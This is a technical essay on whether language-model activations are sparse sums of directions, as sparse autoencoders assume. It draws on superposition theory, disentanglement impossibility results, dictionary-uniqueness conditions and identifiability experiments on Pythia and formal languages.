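# Do language-model activations have the sparse linear structure that sparse autoencoders assume?

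## What a sparse autoencoder assumes about a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts they can study separately. It has become one of the standard tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies that apply the method to language.

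A sparse autoencoder assumes that each activation is a sum of a few vectors from a long, fixed list. If language models store information this way, the autoencoder might find that list. Training will produce a list even if they do not, because the autoencoder can only describe activations as sums of this kind.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the activation. Most work on sparse autoencoders uses activations from the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds its output to. The individual coordinates of this vector have no particular meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment. If you multiply the vector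 by a random invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the next layer's weights, the model behaves exactly as before, but the coordinates are entirely different. Anything interpretable in the residual stream therefore lies along directions that researchers have to find.

That there are such directions is an old observation. In word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to single words, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Later work trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property off an activation, and recovered sentiment or the state of a board game. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from these cases. A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents, for example that the text is in French. The hypothesis gives each feature i a direction Wᵢ, and if the features have values v₁, v₂ and so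 on, the activation is

v₁W₁ + v₂W₂ + …

The features may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text; only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues give three reasons to expect that step to be linear. A neuron that matches its input against a template gives a larger output for a better match, a neuron in the next layer can read a linearly stored feature in a single step, and separate directions may help a network generalise beyond the cases it has seen. These are reasons linear storage would be useful, so they make it likely but don't establish that it is universal.

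A d-dimensional space can hold only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but a language model plausibly represents far more than d properties, or features. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can do this by assigning features to directions that are almost at right angles, the number of which grows exponentially with d. This causes some interference, where one active feature looks like a faint trace of others, but interference is rare if features are rarely active.

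Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network trained to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a nonlinearity. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment shows that superposition is useful when features are sparse. Because the researchers built the sparsity into the data, it doesn't test whether a language model's features are sparse, and they say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

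Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims: features enter the activation linearly (linear representation), and a linear readout can recover them (linear accessibility). Suppose that at most k of m features are active at once. If the readout may be nonlinear, classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, imply that on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough. With 50 active features out of a million, that expression is about 500, before a constant factor. Linear accessibility requires more dimensions, but Garg and colleagues prove that the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition therefore has enough capacity for the hypothesis to hold, but this is not evidence that activations contain a sparse code.

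### The autoencoder and its two scores

Write x for an activation with d numbers and m for the number of hidden units in the autoencoder, with m much larger than d. The autoencoder computes

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

where E is the encoder matrix, D the decoder matrix, b and c learned offsets, and σ a nonlinearity that sets most entries to zero. The vector z is the code and x̂ the reconstruction. Each hidden unit, or latent, has its own column of D, which is a direction in activation space. The set of columns is the dictionary and m is its width. A latent is a candidate for a feature, and calling it one before any test would settle the question by vocabulary.

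Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

averaged over many tokens: squared reconstruction error plus a penalty S on codes that are not sparse, with λ setting the exchange rate. Three versions are common.

- ReLU replaces negative entries with zero, and S is the sum of the absolute values in the code (the L1 penalty), which also drags the active entries towards zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest entries, replaces the rest with zero and needs no penalty.
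- JumpReLU keeps an entry only if it exceeds a learned threshold specific to that latent, and S counts the entries that remain.

Researchers usually report L0 and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). L0 is the average number of non-zero entries in z, so for TopK it equals k. FVU is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations, so perfect reconstruction scores 0 and always guessing the mean activation scores 1. One autoencoder in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, so well under one percent of the dictionary is active on a typical token. The largest autoencoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

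### One activation by hand

Take three dimensions and a dictionary of five directions, each of length one:

| Latent | Direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

We set the offsets and the mean activation to zero. We can build an activation that fits the assumption by adding 2 units of direction 4, 1 unit of direction 3 and a little noise, (0.1, 0, −0.1), which gives x = (1.3, 1.6, 0.9).

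The best code with two active latents uses the pair that generated x. It puts 2.06 on latent 4 and 0.9 on latent 3, slightly off the true 2 and 1 because it soaks up some of the noise. The reconstruction is (1.236, 1.648, 0.9) and the error is (0.064, −0.048, 0), with squared length 0.0064. The squared length of x is 5.06, so the FVU is 0.0064/5.06, or about 0.001. (In practice FVU is a ratio of averages over many tokens; a single token keeps the arithmetic short.)

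Finding that code is a separate problem. If the rows of E are the five directions, each latent's value is its dot product with x. The values are 1.3, 1.6, 0.9, 2.06 and 1.68, so TopK with k = 2 keeps latents 4 and 5. But direction 5 contributed nothing to x. Its value of 1.68 is interference, with 0.96 from its overlap with direction 4 and 0.80 from its overlap with direction 3, less 0.08 from the noise. Decoding these two values gives an FVU of 0.26, so the encoder loses about a quarter of the variance even though the dictionary and the sparsity are correct.

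A trained encoder can do better because its rows need not equal the decoder's directions. The overlaps can also be much smaller in thousands of dimensions than in three. But Lamsiyah and colleagues note that one encoder shared by all inputs can still find a worse code than a separate optimisation for each input would. A high FVU may therefore result from a weak encoder or from activations that are not sparse.

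The example also shows two ways to make the test trivial. With three latents active, directions 1, 2 and 3 can exactly reproduce any vector with non-negative entries, including x, whether or not anything sparse produced it. And if we add a sixth direction that points along x, one latent is enough. Gao and colleagues note more generally that an infinitely wide dictionary can reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". A claim of sparsity is therefore meaningful only if k is far below d and the dictionary's width is limited.

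### What has to be true

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, state the linear representation hypothesis formally as z = Wf, where z is the activation, f is a vector of feature values and W is a matrix that stays the same for every input. Superposition adds that f has more entries than z. These two statements alone exclude almost nothing, because once the columns of W span the space, some f satisfies the equation for any activation, even one made of random numbers. Engels and colleagues state the hypothesis as a *sparse* sum of directions, and the added restrictions can be tested. There are five, and any one of them could fail while the others hold.

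A sparse autoencoder assumes that the contributions of different features add. The residual stream is a sum over layers by construction, but this assumption concerns a sum over features. It requires "this text is French" to contribute the same vector whether or not the text is also a legal contract. Elhage and colleagues call the underlying property decomposability, which means that the meaning of one feature does not depend on the values of the others. If French contracts had their own vector, different from French plus contract, additivity would fail, and a wide dictionary could hide the failure by using a latent for the combination.

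Each feature's contribution must lie along a single direction, and the feature's strength changes only the contribution's length. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that early definitions of the hypothesis included the claim that features are one-dimensional, and that later work has refuted it. The usual counterexamples are circular features, such as one for the days of the week. Sparse autoencoders still build in the requirement, because each latent has exactly one column of D. One can treat a circle as two features, one per coordinate, and Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. This preserves linearity but gives up decomposability, because neither coordinate means much without the other.

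A sparse autoencoder assumes that only a few contributions are active on any one token, which is why it is called sparse. This assumption can't be tested without specific values for k, the number of active contributions, and for the autoencoder's width. What counts as "few" is still a matter of convention, and nobody has derived from theory what k should be for a given model. Gao and colleagues restrict their fitted law for reconstruction error to small k because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d, the dimension of the activations.

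A sparse autoencoder uses the same dictionary for every token, which assumes that a feature's direction stays the same across contexts. If the direction shifted, the dictionary would need many near-copies of the feature. The evidence on this assumption is ambiguous. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on ordinary web-style pretraining text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat-formatted text have them. That might mean that the model uses other directions in chat. It might equally mean that the pretraining text contained too few refusals for the autoencoder to learn a good latent for them, which would leave the assumption intact.

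A sparse autoencoder assumes that the remainder, the part of an activation its sum of features does not capture, is small and is noise. These are separate conditions, since a remainder of any size can have structure or lack it. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map from the activation predicts much of the remainder, which suggests that it is not just noise.

The five conditions do not require features to be recognisable to people. A model's activations could be perfectly sparse sums of directions even if most of those directions tracked intermediate quantities with no name in English. Conversely, even a large number of clearly labelled latents would not show that the five conditions hold.

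### The rival accounts

Three other accounts of activations remain in play, and each keeps some of the five conditions while dropping others.

The mildest change to the assumption keeps the sparse sum and adds a dense part, which is present on every token and can't be described by a few features from any dictionary. Gao and colleagues raised this possibility when they found that their curves of error against width fitted much better with a constant term, representing error that remains at any width. They suggested "other kinds of structures" in the activations, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. A much larger change is to assume a dense distributed code, in which most components carry information on every input and no small set of active features describes the activation. Sparse superposition is not the only way to pack in more features than dimensions. The last alternative keeps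 few features active at a time, but each occupies a plane, a larger subspace or a curved surface instead of a single direction.

The table lists the results to expect from the main kinds of test under each account. These expectations are qualitative and follow from the definitions, assuming that training finds a dictionary close to the best one available.

| Test | Sparse sum of directions | Sparse sum plus a dense part | Dense distributed code | Sparse sum of multi-dimensional or curved features |
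|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with synthetic data of known sparsity | Scores match those of sparse data | Scores match sparse data with a dense component mixed in | Scores match those of dense data | Scores close to sparse data, with more latents active than features |
| Error as the dictionary widens, L0 fixed | Falls to a low noise level | Falls, then flattens at the size of the dense part | Stays high and falls very slowly | Goes on falling slowly as latents cover each feature more finely |
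| What the leftover error looks like | Small, without structure | Much of it predictable from the activation, if the dense part keeps to its own subspace | Large on nearly every token | Concentrated on tokens where such a feature is active |
| Latents active on a large share of tokens | Few, and better training removes them | A stable set that returns in every training run | Many, with no stable set | Few, except for features such as position that every token has |
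| Relations among latents | Little beyond features that occur together in text | Dense latents share a subspace | No stable groups | Groups of latents that share a subspace and divide one feature between them |
| Models with a different built-in assumption | No gain over plain sparsity | Gain from adding a dense term | Gain from dropping sparsity | Gain from grouped or curved units |

Some of these accounts are hard to tell apart. If many latents cover a curved feature, each active on one stretch of it, the result looks much like a set of ordinary sparse features when judged by reconstruction error alone. Only the geometry of the latents distinguishes the two. If a dictionary is too narrow, the features it misses can add up to what looks like a dense part. More than one account can also be true of the same layer. A model might have sparse directions for topics, a circle for weekdays and a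 dense remainder in one layer, in which case the useful question is how much of the activation each account covers.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separated two readings of the hypothesis that researchers had been conflating. On the weak reading, some or many of the features a network uses are linear directions. On the strong reading, all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak claim well supported and the strong one speculative, and pointed out that finding more directions does little to support the strong claim, because examples chosen for fitting a pattern don't show how much fails to fit it. Applied to activations, the strong claim is that sparse directions account for essentially the whole vector. This translation is inexact, since an activation could contain variance that the model never uses, but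 it is the version that reconstruction tests address.

Smith gives several arguments against the strong claim, some more relevant to activations than others. One concerns composition. A model might represent coloured shapes with six directions, three for colours and three for shapes. A dictionary with enough latents can instead learn nine directions, one for each combination. Its codes are sparser, because each coloured shape activates one latent instead of two, but it has lost the model's separation of colour from shape. A wider dictionary can therefore score better and still be a worse description of the model.

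Another argument is that a model can have knowledge that isn't represented as a direction. Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves according to a rule without containing an explicit statement of it. A network may choose legal knight moves through a collection of heuristics and have no feature for how knights move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may prefer one move to another because of a deep tree search, and the reasons need not appear in any internal vector. In a later review of the post, Smith gave more weight to a related regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. These are strong arguments against the hope that a complete catalogue of features would fully explain the model. They are weaker against the claim about activations,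 because the activations could be perfectly sparse sums of feature directions even if much of the model's competence were in its weights.

Smith's most testable point, made in the discussion under the post, was that if the strong claim held, sufficiently wide autoencoders should converge on one true set of features, perhaps with a visible change in the scaling curves once they reach it. Smith knew of no such sign, even in toy models. This is only suggestive evidence against the strong claim, because convergence may fail for other reasons, such as training difficulties. Published counterexamples are stronger evidence. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that the strong claim is false for some models, including small recurrent networks whose features lie in no linear subspace, although these networks are very different from large language models.

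In retrospect, Smith would have put "is wrong" in the title instead of "could be wrong". In a separate comment, Smith also narrowed the weak claim, after some readers were unimpressed by the sentence calling it well supported. On the narrower reading, the evidence shows that researchers can often find something that a network represents as a direction. This is weaker than saying that networks represent many features this way. Most of the current disagreement is over the wide range of positions between the weak and strong claims.

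Despite these objections, Smith accepts that a decomposition can be useful without being complete. People still use sparse autoencoders to explore and debug models, treating them as an approximation without believing that the latents are the true variables. Sharkey and colleagues add that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary supervised probe for a property that people already know how to label. They consider a sparse autoencoder worthwhile when a reusable vocabulary of small units helps people discover things they had not thought to look for.

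How much of the assumption has to be true therefore depends on the purpose. Finding one worrying representation inside a model requires only the weak claim, and only for that representation. Certifying that no such representation exists, by listing the model's features and checking each one, requires the strong claim. It also requires that the part of the activation the dictionary fails to reconstruct contain nothing of interest.

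## What disentanglement research learned about assumed priors, and whether it applies to sparse codes

Like sparse autoencoders, earlier disentanglement methods assumed a structure, trained on unlabelled data and returned a representation with that structure. Researchers developing these methods in the late 2010s, mainly for images, wanted a code in which each number tracks one factor of variation, such as an object's size or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone cannot single out such a code. They also trained more than 12,000 models to see how much this matters in practice.

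### The factorized prior

The standard tool was the variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over a short code z, and its decoder p(x|z) turns the code back into an image. The best-known version for disentanglement, the β-VAE, maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

averaged over the images. The left-hand term rewards good reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and p(z) is a fixed prior, usually a Gaussian with independent coordinates, so that p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)… This is the factorized prior. With β = 1 the model is an ordinary variational autoencoder, and a larger β pushes the codes harder towards the prior.

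Averaged over the data, the KL term equals I(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), where I(x;z) is the information the code carries about the image and q(z) is the distribution of codes over the data set. A large β therefore limits this information and pushes the code's coordinates towards independence. Like a sparse autoencoder's objective, this one combines a reconstruction term with a penalty on codes that lack the assumed property, with β in place of λ.

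### Two programs that draw the same pictures

Locatello and colleagues proved that if z has more than one coordinate and a factorized density, then infinitely many one-to-one functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

Two Gaussian variables are enough to see why. Suppose a program draws discs whose size depends on z₁ and whose brightness depends on z₂, and that z₁ and z₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

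u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both new variables have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, which is zero. Since they are also jointly Gaussian, they are independent, so (u₁, u₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A second program could start from u₁ and u₂, convert them back to z₁ and z₂, and draw the disc as before. It would produce the same discs with the same frequencies, but raising u₁ by one unit would raise both size and brightness by 0.71.

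It is impossible to tell which program made a collection of discs, however large the collection is. If a method recovers z₁ and z₂ perfectly, its outputs are completely entangled relative to u₁ and u₂. Rotating z₁ and z₂ by any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees gives another such pair.

Other distributions change shape when rotated, so the proof first converts them to Gaussians. It passes each coordinate through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform, and then maps the uniform variables to Gaussians. It rotates those and reverses the conversions. The combined transformation is nonlinear, and the decoder has to compensate for it, which is possible when the decoder is a neural network that can represent almost any function.

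Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility of disentanglement. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but the method needs an inductive bias that picks out one solution, and that solution must be the true one for the data.

### What 12,000 models showed

The experiment combined six variational methods, six regularization strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets of synthetic images with known factors. All the models used the same network architecture and a ten-dimensional code. Six published metrics measured how well each model separated the factors.

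The penalties mostly worked as intended. As regularization grew stronger, the coordinates of codes sampled from the encoder became less correlated. But users of these models usually take the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, and for most methods the coordinates of the mean became more correlated.

Enforcing the assumed prior also did not reliably separate the factors. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and regularization strength together explained 59 percent. The other 41 percent came from the random seed, and a run with bad settings and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with good settings and an unlucky seed.

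The scores available without labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to disentanglement, so users could not rely on them to recognise a good run. Choosing settings on one labelled data set and applying them elsewhere hardly helped. With a new metric and a new data set, the chosen settings matched or beat a random model in 54.9 percent of trials, compared with 80.7 percent when only the seed was new.

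*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer journal version, reports that disentanglement metrics do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because reconstruction error and L0 are computed without labels and nobody has a list of a language model's true features. However, the disentanglement experiments used toy-like images and nonlinear decoders, so their numbers do not transfer to sparse dictionaries.

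### When the assumed prior is wrong

In the impossibility theorem, the disentangled code is tied for best with infinitely many others. If the true factors are correlated, it is no longer among the best. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and body height. A model with one latent for each, and a prior that treats them as independent, would generate tall people with tiny feet, who almost never appear in the data, so it fits worse than a model that mixes the two. They prove that, under a few smoothness conditions, a model with a factorized prior can match the distribution of correlated data only if its code is entangled.

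The researchers trained 4,260 models to measure how correlation in the data affects disentanglement. In synthetic pictures of an object in a room, they varied the correlation between the object's size and the viewing angle. Under the strongest correlation, the entanglement score for that pair was 0.38, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. The score fell to 0.13 under weak correlation and 0.08 under none. The effect was smaller on two other data sets, for example 0.17 against 0.13 on simple two-dimensional shapes. A typical entangled model had one latent that tracked the main trend, where size and angle rise together, and another that tracked deviations from it.

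A little outside information fixed much of this problem. With 100 labelled examples, a linear correction lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor often gave perfect disentanglement, even without labels. Enforcing independence more strongly does not solve the problem. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) reports that no method can place correlated factors in independent subspaces, even with full supervision.

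Sparsity similarly favours latents for combinations of features, as in Smith's example of the coloured shapes. The L1 penalty has the same bias. If two features at right angles each have strength 1, the penalty is 2 when they have separate latents but only √2, about 1.41, when a single latent points along their sum. Features often occur together in language, so this case is probably common.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) responds to the impossibility theorem by restricting the decoder instead of the prior. It requires that, at every point, changing different factors moves the image in perpendicular directions. Under some further conditions, including that all combinations of factor values can occur, it proves that the factors are recoverable even if they are correlated. The restriction is still an inductive bias, as the paper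 acknowledges. The result does not carry over directly to sparse autoencoders, because the corresponding directions in a linear decoder are the columns of D, and a dictionary wider than the activation cannot have all its columns perpendicular to each other.

### Why a sparse code can be unique

The rotation argument applies unchanged to sparse autoencoders if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Rotating the activations doesn't change their distribution. If you also rotate the encoder and decoder, the codes, reconstruction error and penalty stay the same. A dictionary and any rotated copy of it therefore have the same training loss, but training still returns one of them.

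When data are sparse, L0 can distinguish a dictionary from a rotated copy. Suppose that two features lie along the axes of a plane and only one is active at a time. A dictionary with those axes as its columns needs one latent per activation, while a copy rotated by 45 degrees needs two. The nonlinear transformation used in the proof is also ruled out, because a sparse autoencoder's linear decoder cannot compensate for it. Locatello and colleagues point to the older result that independent, non-Gaussian sources can be recovered from linear mixtures. Linearity and sparsity together make the sparse case easier, but both are assumptions about the activations.

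David Donoho and Michael Elad stated a uniqueness condition for a fixed dictionary D in terms of its *spark*, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with at most k active latents each. Suppose two such codes, z and z′, gave the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and since z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, some set of 2k or fewer columns would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition.

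The five-column dictionary from the previous section fails the spark condition for k = 2. Latents 1, 2 and 4 have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), which lie in one plane, so the spark is 3 and only codes with one active latent are guaranteed to be unique. For example, the activation (1, 1, 0) can be written exactly as latents 1 and 2, each at strength 1, or as latent 1 at 0.25 plus latent 4 at 1.25. Both codes have two active latents. The activation that the previous section worked through by hand had only one code with two active latents before noise was added. When the condition fails, some activations are ambiguous, but we can't tell how many from the condition alone.

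In four dimensions, a dictionary of five directions can meet this condition. One example is the four coordinate axes plus (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Any four of these directions are linearly independent but all five together are dependent, so the spark is 5. This exceeds 2k for k = 2, so no two different codes with at most two active latents produce the same activation.

Computing the spark is impractical for large dictionaries, so people use the coherence μ, the largest absolute dot product between two different unit-length columns. Any linearly dependent set of columns must have at least 1 + 1/μ members, because the matrix of dot products for a smaller set is diagonally dominant and therefore invertible. Codes are therefore unique if k < ½(1 + 1/μ). This condition can be stricter than necessary. In the four-dimensional dictionary, μ is 0.5, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for k =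 1, although codes with k = 2 are also unique.

At realistic sizes, the coherence test guarantees unique codes for far fewer active latents than the spark does. A standard lower bound on coherence implies that any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have μ of at least 0.0325, so the test cannot cover more than 15 active latents. For random directions, μ is about 0.19 and the test covers three. Yet random directions almost surely have the largest possible spark, 769, which makes exact codes unique up to k = 384. The gap between 3 and 384 reflects the fact that the spark does not measure robustness to noise. Columns can be linearly independent but so close to dependent that a small error changes the best code.

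A unique code can still be hard to find, because searching for the sparsest exact code is intractable in general (*Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing*). The usual substitute, minimising the L1 norm, needs somewhat more dimensions.

### If the data are less sparse than the code

The spark condition ensures that there is *at most* one code with k active latents, but whether one exists depends on the data. Suppose that latents 1, 2 and 3 of the four-dimensional dictionary are active at strength 1, so that x = (1, 1, 1, 0). A TopK autoencoder with k = 2 would fit x using only two latents, with non-negative strengths.

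The best pair is latent 5 at strength 4/3 with latent 1 at strength 1/3. It reconstructs (1, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔) and leaves a squared error of ⅔, which is 22 percent of the squared length of x. Pairing latent 5 with latent 2 or latent 3 does equally well. The best pair of latents that were both active, such as 1 and 2, has a squared error of 1. So there are three optimal sparse codes, and in each the largest strength is on latent 5, which was not active. The only false assumption is the number of active features, since the dictionary is correct and passes the spark test for k = 2.

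If a layer stores part of its information densely, no k that is small relative to the activation's dimension will be right. An autoencoder given a small k will still return a code with exactly k nonzero entries, but the uniqueness theorem will not apply to that code. The theorem assumes that activations are sparse, so it cannot be evidence that they are.

### One dictionary, two codes

Discussions of sparse autoencoders often fail to distinguish two meanings of identifiability. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, call a model statistically identifiable if separate training runs give the same representation, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if the representation also matches the true variables behind the data. Researchers can test statistical identifiability on real activations by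 training twice and comparing the results. Large disagreement between the runs rules out structural identifiability, but agreement does not establish it, since both runs could share the same wrong bias.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For any k of at least 2, there is a dictionary for which every continuous encoder can be replaced by another continuous encoder that gives the same reconstruction but activates different latents. The only condition on the data is that some reconstruction has a component in a certain plane.

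In the smallest case, k = 2 and the dictionary has the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) plus two unit-length columns along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The activation (1.5, 1.5) is the sum of 1.5 times each axis, and also the sum of about 1.12 times each added column. One encoder can therefore use the axes and another the added columns, with no latent in common. The general construction does the same in a k-dimensional space that contains every column of the dictionary. Such a dictionary is very unlike a trained one, because with k = 40 and 768-dimensional activations it would span only 40 dimensions and reconstruct language-model activations badly. The theorem shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, but it does not show how often trained autoencoders have this problem.

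The remedy starts from the restricted isometry property of compressed sensing. It requires that for every sparse z

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with δ small, which means that any few columns used together are nearly at right angles. Nobody can check every combination in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues impose the condition only on combinations that occur, namely the latents active on any two inputs taken together. They then prove that two autoencoders trained on the same data have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to the order and sign of the latents, if the following also hold.

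- For each latent, there are two observed sets of active latents that have only that latent in common, and no two latents always occur together.
- The codes that share a set of active latents vary enough to fill some region of k-dimensional space.
- The reconstruction error stays below a fixed bound on every activation.

The remaining conditions are milder. The activations must be bounded, and the codes must be the least-squares best for the latents they use. Nelson and colleagues strengthened the condition on variety after discovering that their original version was too weak when they translated the proof into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They regard violations of the new condition as pathological. One such violation, a region where the activations vary in fewer than k ways, might be less unusual than it sounds if several latents together describe one position on a curve.

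The bound on the error is the hard condition to meet. Even with δ = 0, the bound in the proof is ζ/(24√k), where ζ measures the variety of the codes and cannot exceed about 1 for activations of length one. For k = 40, the length of the error must therefore be below 0.007. The autoencoders they trained on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, had mean squared errors between 0.15 and 0.18, so a typical error had a length of about 0.4. The theorem gives conditions that would make sparse codes reproducible, but it does not cover the autoencoders people train today.

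The experiments compare four designs, including AbsTopK, iSAE and iSAE-ME. AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. iSAE adds a penalty that favours the near-orthogonality condition. iSAE-ME keeps that penalty and replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one. They trained several copies of each design with different seeds and matched the latents across copies. They then measured the cosine similarity of matched directions and the overlap in active latents, which is the number active in both copies divided by the number active in either. Each synthetic data point is an exact sum of 40 out of 4,096 random directions.

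| Design | Synthetic data: similarity of directions | Synthetic data: overlap of active latents | Pythia-160M: similarity of directions | Pythia-160M: overlap of active latents | Pythia-160M: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

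The synthetic columns exaggerate TopK's weakness, since the synthetic codes contain negative values that TopK cannot represent. They still show that a strong enough encoder can recover sparse structure when it exists. On Pythia, the strongest encoder again gave the lowest error, but its copies agreed with each other the least. An overlap of 0.375 means that two copies share about 22 of the 40 latents each activates on a typical token.

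Nelson and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to optimization and say the dictionaries may also have been too small. But the results would fit equally well if the activations were not sums of 40 directions from any dictionary of this size, in which case the copies would have no single solution to converge on. AbsTopK's 0.631 does show that design choices account for a good part of the disagreement between copies trained with plain TopK.

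### Would training produce a sparse linear code?

All of this assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when a trained network would have this structure. They suppose that an unknown nonlinear process generates the inputs from hidden variables z, and that the probabilities of the labels are a softmax of a linear function W*z. A softmax turns scores into probabilities, as in the last step of a language model. The rank r of W* is the number of independent combinations of the hidden variables that matter for the labels. A network with a d-dimensional activation and a linear readout then learns to predict the labels.

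If d is at least r, every optimal network has an activation that is linear in the hidden variables, except for a component that the readout ignores. If at most k hidden variables are non-zero at once, and the true compression from variables to labels has a spark above 2k, the network's compression has the same spark. The hidden variables can then be recovered as the unique sparse solution, even if there are more of them than dimensions. If d is smaller than r, the optimal activation is generically nonlinear. In a simulation with r = 8, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones for every d below 8, and both fitted almost perfectly when d was 8 or more.

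This argument supports the linear part of the assumption better than an appeal to convenience does, but it is less certain to apply to language models. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens using an activation with far fewer dimensions, so d may well be smaller than r, which is the case where linearity fails. The theorem also concerns the activation that the readout uses directly, while most sparse autoencoders work on earlier layers. Finally, Zhou and Klindt assume that the hidden variables are sparse, so the activation's sparsity follows from that assumption, and the theorem gives no independent reason to expect it.

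### An early test on formal languages

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, applied the disentanglement approach to language before these theorems appeared. They trained two-block transformers with 128-dimensional activations on three artificial languages: matched brackets of two types (Dyck-2), arithmetic expressions with the operator first (Expr), and a fragment of English. A known grammar generates each language, so they knew which variables a good representation might contain, such as the number of brackets still open. They then trained autoencoders with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first block.

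TopK autoencoders found recognisable latents. One was active on brackets nested beyond a certain depth, one when exactly one more expression was needed, and others on particular parts of speech. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty consistently failed to find interpretable latents. To test reconstruction, Menon and colleagues replaced the transformer's activation with the autoencoder's output and counted how often the transformer still produced valid strings. The original models did so more than 99 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of valid strings for TopK autoencoders under four ways of normalizing.

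| Language | No normalization | Inputs and decoder normalized, with a learned offset | Inputs normalized | Inputs and reconstructions normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 49.27 | 3.48 | 50.02 | 0.06 |
| Expr | 99.88 | 69.14 | 99.76 | 0.0 |
| English | 92.46 | 50.12 | 80.79 | 0.37 |

With the L1 penalty, only two of the twelve combinations of language and normalization exceeded 2 percent, and the better one reached 33 percent. Menon and colleagues saw this as the same sensitivity to inductive bias that Locatello and Träuble had found in images.

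Changing the recognisable latents also had little effect on the model's output. Forcing the adjective latent to values across its whole range left the mix of parts of speech essentially unchanged, and forcing the counter latent did not change the number of expressions. A latent can match a variable in the grammar without being the direction the model uses for it.

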